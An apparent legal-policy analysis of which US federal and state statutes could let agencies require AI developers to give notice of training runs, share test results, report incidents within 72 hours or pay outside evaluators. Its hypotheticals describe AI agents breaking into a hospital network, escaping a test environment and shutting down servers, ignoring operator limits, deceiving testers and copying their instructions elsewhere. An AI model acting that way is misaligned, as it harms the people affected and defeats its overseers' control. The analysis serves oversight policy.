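BIS gave two reasons for wanting the information. The first was that AI models might soon become important in military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know whether to stimulate their development. Collecting information for this purpose is an ordinary use of the Act. Title III lets the President subsidise a technology that is in short supply, and he can't sensibly do so without knowing who makes it and with what equipment.

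The second reason was to ensure that the models "operate in a safe and reliable manner", which is harder to fit into the Act. Reliability is part of an industry's capability to support defense, and a military buyer cares whether a model works just as it cares whether a jet engine works. But a power to gather information doesn't allow BIS to ensure that models are safe or reliable. A model can also be unsafe in ways that have no bearing on defense supply, for example by giving teenagers bad medical advice.

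The government can point out that Presidents of both parties have used the Act broadly, invoking it for natural gas, medical supplies and clean energy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises this history as a drift towards general economic intervention under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". But Congress was responsible for some of that expansion, since it added emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure to the definition. In most of those uses, however, the government was trying to get more of a product or direct it to particular users, which a general safety rule would not do.

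The foundation also worried about proprietary information and permanent reporting. Section 705 addresses much of the concern about proprietary information by limiting publication and making wilful disclosure a crime, but it doesn't prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing files that BIS holds. The concern about permanent reporting has more legal force when combined with BIS's open-ended questions. The Act requires officials to define the scope of an inquiry before using the power, and a permanent inquiry into topics that "may not be limited to" a list arguably has no defined scope.

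That clause was probably the rule's weakest part. BIS could have defended it by defining its scope in each questionnaire, but a company reading the rule could not have known what it would have to reveal. Bullock thought it was much harder to argue that the proposal was illegal than that it was bad policy. That seems right for the notices and many of the test results, but it seems to understate the legal weakness of the open-ended questions.

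### Applying the test to the five duties

If Congress renewed the Act and BIS issued a final rule under section 705 with all five duties, courts could review every duty because the rule would bind named kinds of companies and carry penalties. The government might claim that "in his discretion" makes the President's choices unreviewable, but a court would probably reject that because Congress tied the discretion to the Act's administration and set conditions on it. Unlike the export control law, sections 705 and 706 do not remove ordinary review, so BIS would have to show that it had the best reading of the Act.

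The duty to report planned training runs is the easiest to defend. A company that reports a plan to use a very large amount of computing power is describing its productive capacity, which industrial surveys already cover. The threshold of 10^26 operations would then be a technical judgment for BIS to explain.

Existing test results are also "information", and a developer normally keeps them in its records. BIS would need to connect the results to the national defense, which it could easily do for tests of whether a model can attack power grids or find flaws in military software. A demand for results on political bias or flattery would be much harder to justify, unless the military was buying the model for work in which those faults mattered.

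A court would probably conclude that section 705 lets BIS learn what companies know and have, and makes them put some effort into writing it down, but doesn't let BIS order them to run prescribed tests. The textual question is closer than it first seems. Section 705 doesn't mention tests, but it doesn't limit BIS to existing documents either. A "report" is often a new document, and a manufacturer answering a survey may have to estimate how many parts it could make in an emergency. BIS could argue that running a test is just a more laborious way of answering a question, but this argument has no obvious limit. If "obtain such information" lets BIS order any experiment whose result it would like to know, BIS could set a company's research agenda. Each verb in the section also describes the government collecting something or looking at it.

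BIS might also rely on sections 704 and 107 of the Act. Section 704 lets the President issue regulations "appropriate to carry out this Act", and section 107 requires him to take "appropriate actions" to assure that critical technology comes from reliable sources. But section 107's examples of appropriate actions are limiting government contracts to reliable or domestic suppliers, stockpiling components and developing substitutes, which all concern what the government buys, stores or develops. These examples support a contract that requires a model to pass tests before the Pentagon buys it, but not an order to test models that the Pentagon isn't buying.

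The inspection power offers BIS a partial substitute. It covers a company's "property", and model weights are property. An official who inspects a machine can reasonably ask someone to switch it on, so government staff might be able to run their own tests on the developer's premises. A developer could answer that inspecting property means only looking at it, and could refuse entry without a warrant. No court appears to have decided how this power applies to software, and the outcome is hard to predict.

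Incident reports pass the first part of the textual test because they are reports. The harder question is whether they serve the statute's purpose. An AI agent breaking into a hospital network concerns the protection of critical infrastructure, and a model sold to the military that ignores its operator's limits bears on whether the industry can supply reliable systems. Anthropic's visa-application incident is a marginal case because no vital system failed. A definition of "serious incident" that covered every such event would probably exceed section 705, unless BIS could show that small failures of control predict ones that threaten defense or infrastructure.

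A court would almost certainly strike down the requirement that companies pay an outside evaluator, because the Act's inspection power doesn't mention private inspectors paid by the company. The Act also entitles witnesses to the usual fees and mileage, which is weak evidence that Congress didn't expect companies to finance the government's investigations. It is only weak evidence because every company bears some cost of answering questions.

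The major questions doctrine probably wouldn't change these results, because section 705 only lets officials collect information. If BIS read "information" broadly enough to cover any experiment, it could no longer rely on that limit.

| Question | Notice of a training run | Existing test results | Prescribed tests | Incident reports in 72 hours | Paid outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
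| Is the tool in section 705? | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Does it serve the Act? | Yes | For risks to defense or infrastructure | For the same risks | For some incidents | Only weakly |
| Does BIS have discretion? | Over threshold, timing and form | Over which relevant results to request | Only if "information" includes new experiments | Over deadline and details | No |
| Does BIS's view carry weight? | Some, from past surveys | A little | Very little | A little | Very little |
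| Is the power too large? | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly |
| What must BIS explain? | Why 10^26 | Why it needs these results | Why these tests, and at what cost | Why 72 hours | Why officials can't do the work |
| **Verdict** | Valid | Valid if limited to relevant risks | Invalid | Valid if limited to relevant incidents | Invalid |
| **Confidence** | High, about 85% | Fairly high, about 75% | Fairly high, about 75% | Moderate, about 60% | High, about 90% |
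| **Main reason** | Ordinary survey of capacity | Records that the company already has | Creates new facts instead of collecting existing ones | A report, but often on a subject outside the Act | No provision for private inspectors |

The percentages are rough estimates of how likely a court is to reach each verdict. Very few courts have interpreted the Act, so even the high estimates could be wrong.

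### A rule with a better chance

BIS could improve its legal position most by dropping prescribed tests and paid evaluators. It could instead require developers to hand over any results they have from testing a model for a particular danger, or state that they have none. The rule would not order anyone to run a test, but a developer that had to report having no test results on attacks on power grids would have a strong incentive to get some.

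BIS should then say which parts of the Act the reports help it administer. The President could first designate frontier models as a "critical technology", as the Act's definitions allow. BIS could explain that it needs the notices to decide whether Title III subsidies are necessary, and the test results to judge which suppliers are reliable. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that BIS use the information only to secure a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI. That limit would have moved the rule closer to the statute, though it may have read as an industry request for restraint.

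The list of topics should be closed. If BIS wanted to ask about something new, it could amend the rule, or at least publish the scope and purpose of the new inquiry before sending questions. The definition of an incident should require harm, or a serious risk of harm, to defense systems, critical infrastructure or another subject in the Act's definition of national defense. BIS could base the technical part of the definition on "control incident" from the October 2026 practices and add this harm requirement. The wording should be precise, because a developer that wilfully fails to report could face criminal charges.

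The condition about existing data needs more attention now than it did in 2024, because NSA tests some models under the June 2026 framework, and NIST and NSA invite developers to share incident reports. A developer could argue that the government already has what BIS is asking for. BIS should ask those agencies what they hold and record the answer. It could reasonably find voluntary reports inadequate, since companies choose what to share, but it has to check first. If a state agency already collected the same incident reports, a developer might argue that it was an "other responsible agency" with adequate data.

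A good record would also include evidence from the Pentagon and infrastructure operators about which models they use and what happened when those models failed. BIS would need to estimate the cost to each company and respond to the practical objections from 2024, such as Anthropic's request for reports twice a year. It should justify the 72-hour deadline and state that if a court strikes down one duty, the others remain in force.

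### Signs that BIS has gone too far

Even if a rule is well drafted, officials can apply it in ways that exceed the statute. A developer should worry if it can answer follow-up questions only by running a new experiment, especially with seven days to reply, because BIS is then in effect prescribing tests. Section 705 also does not authorize BIS to delay a release, so a developer should worry if BIS keeps declaring answers incomplete while a model awaits release, or implies that the company should not release the model until the questions stop.

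A court could also consider the subjects of the questions. Questions about chips, security, military uses and attacks on infrastructure belong in a survey under this Act, but questions about copyright, political opinions or the effect of chatbots on schools don't. A court would be suspicious if BIS routinely passed the answers to agencies that enforce consumer law, since those agencies aren't administering the Act.

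If BIS collected reports for several years and no official used them for anything the Act covers, such as writing an industry study, considering a subsidy or assessing a supplier, it would also be hard to believe that the reports were necessary to administer the Act. BIS could show how it uses the reports by publishing a short annual account, without company secrets, of what it learned and which decisions under the Act the information affected.

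## Other federal statutes an agency might use, and what courts have said about them

The Defense Production Act ties reporting to national defense, so an agency worried about other harms needs a different statute. Several older laws contain general language, but most give an agency power over only one kind of company, such as telephone carriers or carmakers, and so don't cover frontier developers. The main exception is the Federal Trade Commission's power to demand reports, which covers most businesses in the country.

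### Phone companies and data breaches

Section 201(b) of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a carrier's "practices" in connection with its communication service to be "just and reasonable". It also lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) make the rules necessary to enforce that standard. The section doesn't mention data breaches or AI.

In December 2023 the FCC relied partly on these words to require carriers to report breaches of customers' personal information, such as Social Security numbers, to the government and to the customers. Industry groups sued, and a Sixth Circuit panel upheld the rule two to one in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025). The panel ruled after *Loper Bright* and did not defer to the FCC. The case is probably the closest thing to a precedent for requiring AI incident reports under general statutory language.

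Judge Stranch, writing for the majority, rejected the more specific of the two sources of authority the FCC had offered. Section 222(a), which Congress added in 1996, requires carriers to protect customers' "proprietary information". But the rest of section 222 contains detailed rules and exceptions for particular categories, such as records of a customer's calls, and none of them covers Social Security numbers. On the FCC's reading, a carrier could have shared call records for billing or in an emergency, but not a customer's name. Congress had also used the phrase "personally identifiable information" in its laws on cable and satellite television, so it knew how to protect that information when it wanted to.

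Stranch accepted the older and vaguer provision as a basis for the reporting requirement. Dictionaries from 1934 defined a "practice" broadly, as a usual way of doing something. The Supreme Court had held in *Global Crossing v. Metrophones* (2007) that a carrier's failure to pay payphone operators was a practice, and she reasoned that a failure to report breaches could be one too. She read "in connection with" to require a close and direct link to the communication service, and found one because carriers collect the data while providing that service. Both sides agreed that Congress had left the FCC to decide which practices are unjust or unreasonable, so once reporting counted as a practice, the FCC had real discretion over what to require.

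The vague provision supported the rule when the specific one didn't because a judge can infer what Congress left out from a detailed scheme, but not from a short general prohibition. An agency looking for authority to require AI reports might do better with a general prohibition, as long as no related detailed scheme addresses the same subject.

The challengers thought that section 222 was such a scheme and should limit section 201(b). Stranch answered that a specific provision displaces a general one only for the conduct it addresses. Judge Griffin dissented. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), he objected that the majority had let the FCC "regulate virtually anything a carrier does in its business" and had made section 222 superfluous. Later events give his first objection some support. The challengers told the court in July 2026 that the FCC was already using the decision's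 reasoning to propose rules on where carriers put their call centres and what language the staff speak.

The majority also noted that the Federal Trade Commission polices data security at most companies but has no power over carriers when they act as carriers, so a ruling against the FCC would leave a gap in protection. Griffin replied that other laws covered carriers and that Congress should fill any remaining gap. An agency should be careful about borrowing the majority's argument for AI, because Stranch used the gap only as additional support after she had found the authority in the text. If a statute's text doesn't give an agency that authority, the lack of a federal AI reporting law is mainly a reason for Congress to write one.

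The 2025 decision no longer has legal force. On July 31, 2026, most of the Sixth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case as a full court, and their order, *Ohio Telecom Ass'n et al. v. FCC et al* (2026), vacated the panel's decision and judgment. The government had opposed rehearing and described the dispute as narrow in the FCC's *Response to Petitions for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), even though the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had voted against the rule as a commissioner and the agency had not decided whether to keep it.

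The full court might not settle what section 201(b) means, because it could strike the rule down under the Congressional Review Act without deciding whether failing to report is a "practice". In 2017 Congress used that Act to disapprove a larger set of FCC privacy rules that included breach reporting, and the Act forbids an agency to reissue a disapproved rule in substantially the same form. The panel thought that one part of the old package was different enough from the whole. The industry groups worried that this would make it harder for Congress to get rid of a rule permanently (Neenan, *Telecom Industry Groups to Sixth Circuit*, 2026). At argument in October, the judges asked both sides hard questions about the Act (Neenan, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*, 2026).

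That outcome would still matter for AI. If an agency adopted all five duties in one rule and Congress disapproved it, then on the challengers' view a later administration could not reinstate the incident-reporting duty alone.

### Why the FCC can't reach a frontier developer

Even if the full court restores the panel's reading, section 201(b) would still apply only to common carriers, companies that carry other people's communications for the public. A separate Sixth Circuit ruling from January 2025 shows that broadening that category would be hard.

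To impose net neutrality rules, which bar internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, the FCC had to classify broadband as a "telecommunications service". It had changed the classification several times since 2002, and courts applying *Chevron* had upheld both versions. This time the Sixth Circuit, applying *Loper Bright*, looked for the best reading of the statute and held that providers offer only an "information service" (Inside Global Tech, 2025). It reached a similar result for mobile broadband, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025). The court didn't need the major questions doctrine, which Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* takes as a sign that courts may use the doctrine less now. In August 2025, the groups that had defended the rules decided not to ask the Supreme Court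 to review the decision.

Congress defined an information service as a capability for activities such as "generating", "storing", "transforming" and "processing" information via telecommunications. That is a fair description of a chatbot. If the company that connects a customer to the internet offers an information service, it's very hard to see how the company whose model the customer uses could be a carrier.

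The FCC has some power beyond carriers, but it has to connect that power to a specific duty in the statute. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an order about how Comcast managed its internet traffic because the FCC hadn't done so. So the FCC could perhaps require a phone company to report when an AI agent running its network disconnects thousands of customers. It could also ask that company for its test results. It almost certainly couldn't impose any of the five duties on the model's developer.

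In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC against AT&T and Verizon, as Bode reports in *brendan carr*, a collection of Techdirt articles about the FCC's chairman. The companies had argued that the FCC violated their right to a jury trial when it fined them over the sale of customers' location data. The case was about how the FCC may impose a penalty. It could help an agency with a similar procedure fine a company for a late incident report, but the agency would still need a valid reporting duty to enforce.

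### The AI standard that the President asked for

In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump nevertheless told the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The instruction doesn't specify what developers would have to report or which provision of the Communications Act would let the FCC require it.

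Carr said the next day that the FCC would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). In January he compared the idea to the light regulation of the early internet (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *CES2026*). But the FCC's deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department identified state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and Commerce had still not published that list in late April, though it was due on March 11 (Axios, 2026, *Trump's missed AI deadlines*). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) did not include an FCC standard among the main federal attempts to override state AI laws, which it listed as the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission.

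The FCC had separately asked whether it should use section 253 of the Communications Act against state AI laws. That section lets it override state and local rules that effectively prevent companies from offering telecommunications. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected. In the filing published by the California Attorney General, they argued that AI is already in everything from film recommendations to online shopping, far outside the FCC's authority. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) quotes them as writing that the FCC could not plausibly claim this power "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy".

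INCOMPAS, a trade association that supported the inquiry, defended it as a targeted effort that "does not regulate AI models writ large". That may be right about section 253, but it is also a good reason to doubt that the same statute supports a reporting standard for AI models generally.

The Supreme Court wrote in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act", or to override state law, until Congress grants it that power. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws after giving up its authority to issue such rules itself. The FCC may hold a proceeding on AI, invite comments and publish what it learns, but courts would very probably strike down a binding standard for AI developers issued under its present statute.

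### The Federal Trade Commission's power to demand reports

The FTC is in a much stronger position because section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it require companies, "by general or special orders", to file "annual or special" reports or answer specific questions. The reports can cover a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and relations with other businesses. The FTC doesn't have to suspect a violation first. Congress excluded some companies, including banks, but the section covers frontier developers that operate as ordinary businesses.

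The leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), does not depend on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court decided 34 years later. The FTC had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with a court decree against fixing prices. The producers argued that section 6(b) was for general economic surveys, not for checking on particular companies. The Court disagreed, holding that an agency with this kind of power can investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

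A later case concerned how much work the FTC can demand. In the 1970s it ordered hundreds of large manufacturers to report their finances separately for each line of business. Many of them said this would require costly changes to how they organised their data. The appeals court in Washington enforced the orders in *In re FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978). It also held that the FTC did not have to go through notice and comment, because the orders were part of an investigation.

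The FTC already uses this power on AI companies. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked, among other things, how the companies test and monitor for harm to children. That request is quite close to the second duty, handing over the results of existing tests.

A notice of a large training run would also fit the statute, since the run is part of a company's "business" and "conduct". The difficulty would be showing that the information is relevant to the FTC's work of protecting consumers and competition. The FTC could easily explain why it wants to know about a model that millions of people will use. It would have to explain more if it ordered a company to report whether a model helps to design weapons, though the statute's words are broad and the *Morton Salt* standard is easy to meet.

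Whether the FTC can require incident reports is a closer question. "Special" reports can plausibly include a report on each serious incident, and the FTC may set any "reasonable period" for filing. But a permanent order to report future events within 72 hours would go beyond the usual one-time study. The penalty also does little to enforce a short deadline. The daily fine, originally $100 and now somewhat higher because of inflation, starts only if the company is still in default 30 days after the FTC notifies it, so a developer could file a month late and pay nothing unless the FTC went to court sooner for an order to comply.

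The Paperwork Reduction Act would also be a practical obstacle for the FTC. An agency that puts identical questions to ten or more companies generally needs approval from the White House budget office, after two rounds of public notice. The FTC could avoid this requirement by sending an order to only nine developers, but not if it imposed a standing duty on the whole industry.

Section 6(b) probably wouldn't let the FTC prescribe tests. The line-of-business orders made companies reorganise and estimate financial information about past sales, which is different from making them run an experiment. Nothing in the section covers a private evaluator. The FTC could still have provided much of the legal basis that the Super Intelligence Force's October demand for incident reports lacked. To do so, the FTC's chairman, who helps to lead the Force, would have needed a vote of the Commission and a written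 order.

### Unfairness, deception and the rule on non-competes

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress later limited unfairness to practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. Courts have accepted that the section covers new technology. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), for instance, a federal appeals court held that a hotel company's poor data security could be unfair. The FTC normally applies section 5 by suing one company at a time after something has gone wrong.

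In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI under section 5, as Executive Order 14365 had instructed. According to the FTC (2026), a company that distorts its model's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims may be deceiving its customers. The order had also asked for an explanation of when the ban on deception overrides state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs". In February, Jung (2026) argued in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that courts were unlikely to accept that section 5 overrides such laws, because Congress wrote it in such general terms.

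Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, thinks the FTC's proposal makes a weak case for overriding state laws but takes a fairly aggressive view of the agency's own power over models. If a model can deceive customers by behaving differently from what they reasonably expect, the FTC's theory of deception covers more than political bias. A developer that advertises an agent as staying within the user's limits, while hiding repeated incidents in which it didn't, looks like an easier case of deception than ideological bias. But the FTC could punish only the misleading claim. A developer that promised nothing would have a good defence, and a policy statement creates no duty to report.

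The FTC needs a rule to impose a general duty, and it has had trouble with such rules. In April 2024 it issued a rule banning nearly all non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a competitor. It estimated that about 30 million workers had one. The FTC treated the clauses as an unfair method of competition, which section 5 also prohibits. It based its authority to write the rule on section 6(g), which allows "rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the Act.

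In *Ryan LLC v. FTC* (August 2024), a federal judge in Texas set aside the FTC's noncompete ban nationwide. Judge Brown held that section 6(g) lets the FTC make rules about its own procedures but not rules that decide what businesses may do. She noted that Congress had set no penalty for breaking rules made under the clause and had placed it seventh in a list of mostly investigative powers. She also found the ban unreasonably broad. But a judge in Pennsylvania had refused to block the rule a month earlier, and in 1973 an appeals court had read section 6(g) as the FTC did. In September 2025 the FTC dropped its appeals and accepted the result.

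The agency had clear power over unfair competition, but it lost because the judge thought Congress had authorized it to use that power through lawsuits rather than rules. An agency that relies on a "carrying out" clause to order AI testing would have the same problem.

The FTC has a better source of rulemaking power for deception and unfairness. Section 18 of the FTC Act, added in 1975, lets it define unfair or deceptive practices "with specificity" and include requirements to prevent them. A rule might define it as deceptive to advertise a model as safe for medical questions without first testing it on them, and then prescribe the test. The text supports such a rule reasonably well, but the definition has to be precise. In *Katharine Gibbs School v. FTC* (1979), an appeals court struck down a rule on vocational schools largely because the FTC had imposed requirements, such as refunds, without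 properly defining the unfair practice they were supposed to prevent.

The procedure is also slow, because the FTC must show that the practice is widespread, publish an advance notice and offer a hearing. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down the FTC's rule on cancelling subscriptions because the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis that the Act requires for rules with large economic effects. The court did not need to consider the rule's merits.

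The FTC has had the most success requiring outside evaluators through settlements. When it accuses a company of poor data security, it often ends the case with an order requiring the company to hire an independent assessor every two years and report later incidents to the FTC. The company agrees to those terms to avoid a trial, so they are weak evidence of what the FTC could impose on a developer that had done nothing wrong.

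### Crashes involving automated driving

Another federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required incident reports about AI since June 2021, under a law that Congress first passed in 1966. NHTSA ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The first version of the order gave them one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025 and extended that deadline to five days.

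The provision of the vehicle safety law that NHTSA used doesn't mention AI, but it lets the agency require "any person", "by general or special order", to file reports or answer questions. The law also makes NHTSA responsible for finding safety defects and making manufacturers recall vehicles. A crash report is obvious evidence of a possible defect, whether the driver was a person or a computer. So Congress had already specified the reporting power, the purpose and the industry, and only did not mention one new kind of equipment.

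No court appears to have ruled on the order. Companies have had strong reasons to cooperate, since penalties can exceed $27,000 a day for each violation and the agency also decides on recalls. In 2024 Cruise, a robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports omitted that one of its cars had dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet. If a company challenged the order, NHTSA would probably win, with *Morton Salt* as its best precedent.

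NHTSA could use the same power to demand the results of tests a company has already run on its driving software. It can also set safety standards, which the FTC's reporting power doesn't allow. These standards must be practicable and "stated in objective terms". In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit accepted that a standard may require technology carmakers haven't yet perfected. But it blocked an early airbag requirement because the agency had described the crash-test dummy so loosely that two companies could test the same car and get different results.

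That part of *Chrysler* would be hard to satisfy with a standard on AI behaviour. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a small change in the instructions can change the result. An agency would have to fix the questions, the number of attempts and the scoring in advance. If it published these details, developers could train their models to pass the test.

Even under a valid standard, carmakers certify their own vehicles. They don't need the government's approval before selling them, and they don't strictly have to run the government's test if they have another sound basis for certifying. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme that would involve independent assessments of automated vehicles.

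NHTSA's authority applies only when a vehicle is involved. It could require reports about a frontier model that steers a car, but it would have no authority over an incident in which the same model deleted a hospital's records.

### Cyber incidents, and whether a model can cause one

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) looks like the best fit for the fourth duty. It has the same deadline, since a company that the law covers must report a "covered cyber incident" to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred.

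Congress expressly delegated to CISA the power to define which incidents and which companies count, and *Loper Bright* protects this kind of delegation. CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. It missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for a final rule and set a new target of May 2026. The duty to report begins only on the date set in the final rule.

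CISA can choose among cyber incidents, but only within Congress's definition of the term. An incident must "actually" jeopardise an information system or the information on it, "without lawful authority". Congress expressly excluded events that only threaten to do so, which leaves out most near-misses. It also required the incident to be substantial, with effects such as a serious loss of data or a disruption of business.

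Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment and shuts down its developer's own servers. The developer never authorised that, so the agent arguably acted "without lawful authority". The developer could reply that its own software malfunctioned and that this was not an intrusion. CISA's proposal would help the agency because it covers substantial incidents regardless of their cause. A large developer would probably have to report the incident if it met CISA's definition of a covered company.

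Now suppose the agent breaks into a hospital's network instead. As the victim, the hospital must report the incident if it is covered, but CIRCIA doesn't require a report from whoever caused the harm. This suits AI oversight poorly, because the hospital may not know that an AI model was responsible, while the developer, which can read the agent's records, doesn't have to report anything.

Many worrying events would not count as substantial cyber incidents under this law. A model that deceives its testers, or copies its instructions somewhere it shouldn't, may not harm any information system. In Anthropic's visa-application incident, the agent used a public form in the ordinary way, and nothing suggests it damaged the State Department's systems. The event may be a control incident under the voluntary practices of October, but CISA could hardly call it a substantial cyber incident.

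CISA could define its terms to clearly include attacks by AI agents, and ask on the report form whether an AI system was involved. A judge should accept both. If CISA required developers to report every loss of control, it would be rewriting the part of the definition that Congress reserved for itself. The law also gives CISA no power to order evaluations.

### Cybersecurity checks for drinking water

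EPA once tried to create an evaluation duty by reinterpreting its existing regulations, but it had to give up within eight months. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, states regularly carry out "sanitary surveys" of water systems, which EPA's regulations describe as on-site reviews of a system's source, facilities, "equipment, operation and maintenance". In March 2023, EPA told the states in a memorandum that the surveys must now cover cybersecurity, reasoning that the computers that control pumps and chemicals are also equipment.

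EPA was addressing a real danger, since a hacker who controls a water system's chemicals can poison people, and its reading of "equipment" was not absurd. But Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two associations of water suppliers, and argued that EPA had imposed a new duty without notice and comment. They also pointed out that Congress had dealt with the subject in 2018, when it told water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their own computer systems and certify to EPA that they had done so. Congress had not required an inspector to check the assessments, and it had left smaller systems out.

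The Eighth Circuit suspended the memorandum in July 2023 while the case continued, and EPA withdrew it in October. The court's order gave no reasons, so it isn't a ruling on what the statute means. *Chevron* was still law at the time, but it offered little help to an agency that had issued a memorandum instead of a rule.

An agency that wants AI evaluations could easily repeat both mistakes. Many regulators can inspect "equipment", "facilities" or "systems", and a model that runs a factory or a power plant is arguably part of one. An agency that used a memorandum to add model testing to its inspections would invite the same objections. It would do better to check whether Congress had already provided a milder form of self-assessment, and then to adopt a rule after public comment. Even then, the duty would fall on the plant that uses the model. EPA's powers over drinking water support none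 of the five duties for a developer.

### Why NIST can only offer tests

NIST has the most relevant technical staff of any federal body but the least power. It began as a national laboratory for weights and measures, created by a 1901 law. Congress authorised it to develop standards, do research, help industry and test things on request, sometimes for a fee. A law passed at the start of 2021 gave it AI tasks of the same kind, such as developing a voluntary framework for managing risk.

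The Commerce Department set up NIST's AI centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. The centre can also test a model without the developer's agreement if the weights are public, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. If a company keeps its weights private and declines to cooperate, NIST cannot order it to allow testing or penalise it for refusing.

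No court has had to decide whether NIST can require AI evaluations or incident reports, because NIST has not claimed that power. The best evidence on the question is an unrelated law, the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the World Trade Center collapsed. The Act lets NIST investigate building failures and, for that purpose, gives it access to disaster sites and the power to subpoena evidence. A judge would ask why Congress granted those powers for buildings if NIST already had them for everything it studies. Even under that Act, NIST can only recommend changes to building codes.

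NIST can still help an agency that has legal authority under its own statute. The FTC could ask in a section 6(b) order for results in a format that NIST designed, and NHTSA could base a test procedure on NIST's research. A voluntary agreement can also cover all five duties, including prescribed tests and a paid evaluator, for as long as the developer is willing.

### The statutes compared

The last column assumes that the agency follows the right procedure and explains its choices.

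| Statute | Words the agency would use | Closest ruling | What it could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 201(b) | "Practices" in connection with a communication service | Panel upheld data-breach reports in 2025; full court vacated the decision in 2026 | Incident reports from carriers; nothing from developers |
| FTC Act, section 6(b) | "Annual or special" reports | *Morton Salt* (1950), for the FTC | Notice of a training run; existing test results; possibly incident reports |
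| FTC Act, sections 5 and 18 | "Unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | *Katharine Gibbs* (1979), against the FTC | Possibly tests that support specific safety claims; an outside evaluator by settlement |
| Vehicle safety law | Reports "by general or special order" | None on the crash order; *Chrysler* (1972) on test standards | Crash reports and existing results for driving systems; performance standards with objective tests |
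| CIRCIA | "Covered cyber incident" | None | Reports of substantial cyber incidents, usually from the victim |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | "Equipment" and "operation", from EPA's own rule | Eighth Circuit suspended EPA's memorandum in 2023 | Nothing from developers |
| NIST's statute | Research, standards and voluntary testing | None | Nothing; all five duties by agreement |

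## State AI laws and the deference state courts give

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about frontier models, so agencies there don't have to argue that an old statute covers AI. An agency may still find that the law omits an incident it is worried about, as happened in California less than a year after the governor signed the law. Whether the agency can fill such a gap depends partly on how much state courts defer to it, and state courts don't have to follow the federal rule on deference.

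### State courts follow their own rules

*Loper Bright* rests on the federal APA, but a state court reviewing a state agency applies state law and may give the agency more or less deference than a federal court would. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, published within days of the decision, made this point about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor later vetoed. A reader replied by asking whether state judges might adopt the Supreme Court's approach anyway.

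Some states ended judicial deference to agencies before the federal courts did. In 2018 Florida's voters amended the state constitution to forbid judges to defer to an agency's reading of a statute or rule. Wisconsin's highest court gave up deference the same year, and the legislature then put the change into a statute. Ohio's highest court followed in 2022. An agency in one of these states would have to persuade a court that its reading is right, much as a federal agency now must.

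California's leading case on deference is *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had bought musical instruments without paying tax because it meant to resell them, but then gave some away as promotional gifts. The state tax board's published guide indicated that Yamaha owed tax on the gifts, and a lower court gave the guide nearly the force of a regulation. The California Supreme Court held that this was too much deference for a summary written by the board's lawyers.

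The court distinguished two kinds of agency statement. When an agency makes a rule under power the legislature has delegated to it, a court asks only whether the rule falls within that power and is reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. When an agency only interprets the law, a court gives its view as much weight as the agency's expertise, care and consistency deserve. The second standard is close to the one in *Skidmore*, which the court quoted.

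A California agency with delegated power to make rules can regulate practices that its statute doesn't mention. In *Association of California Insurance Companies v. Jones* (2017), the California Supreme Court upheld a regulation that treated an estimate of the cost of rebuilding a home as misleading if it left out certain expenses. The statute didn't mention such estimates, but it banned misleading statements by insurers, and the legislature had told the insurance commissioner to make the rules needed to administer it.

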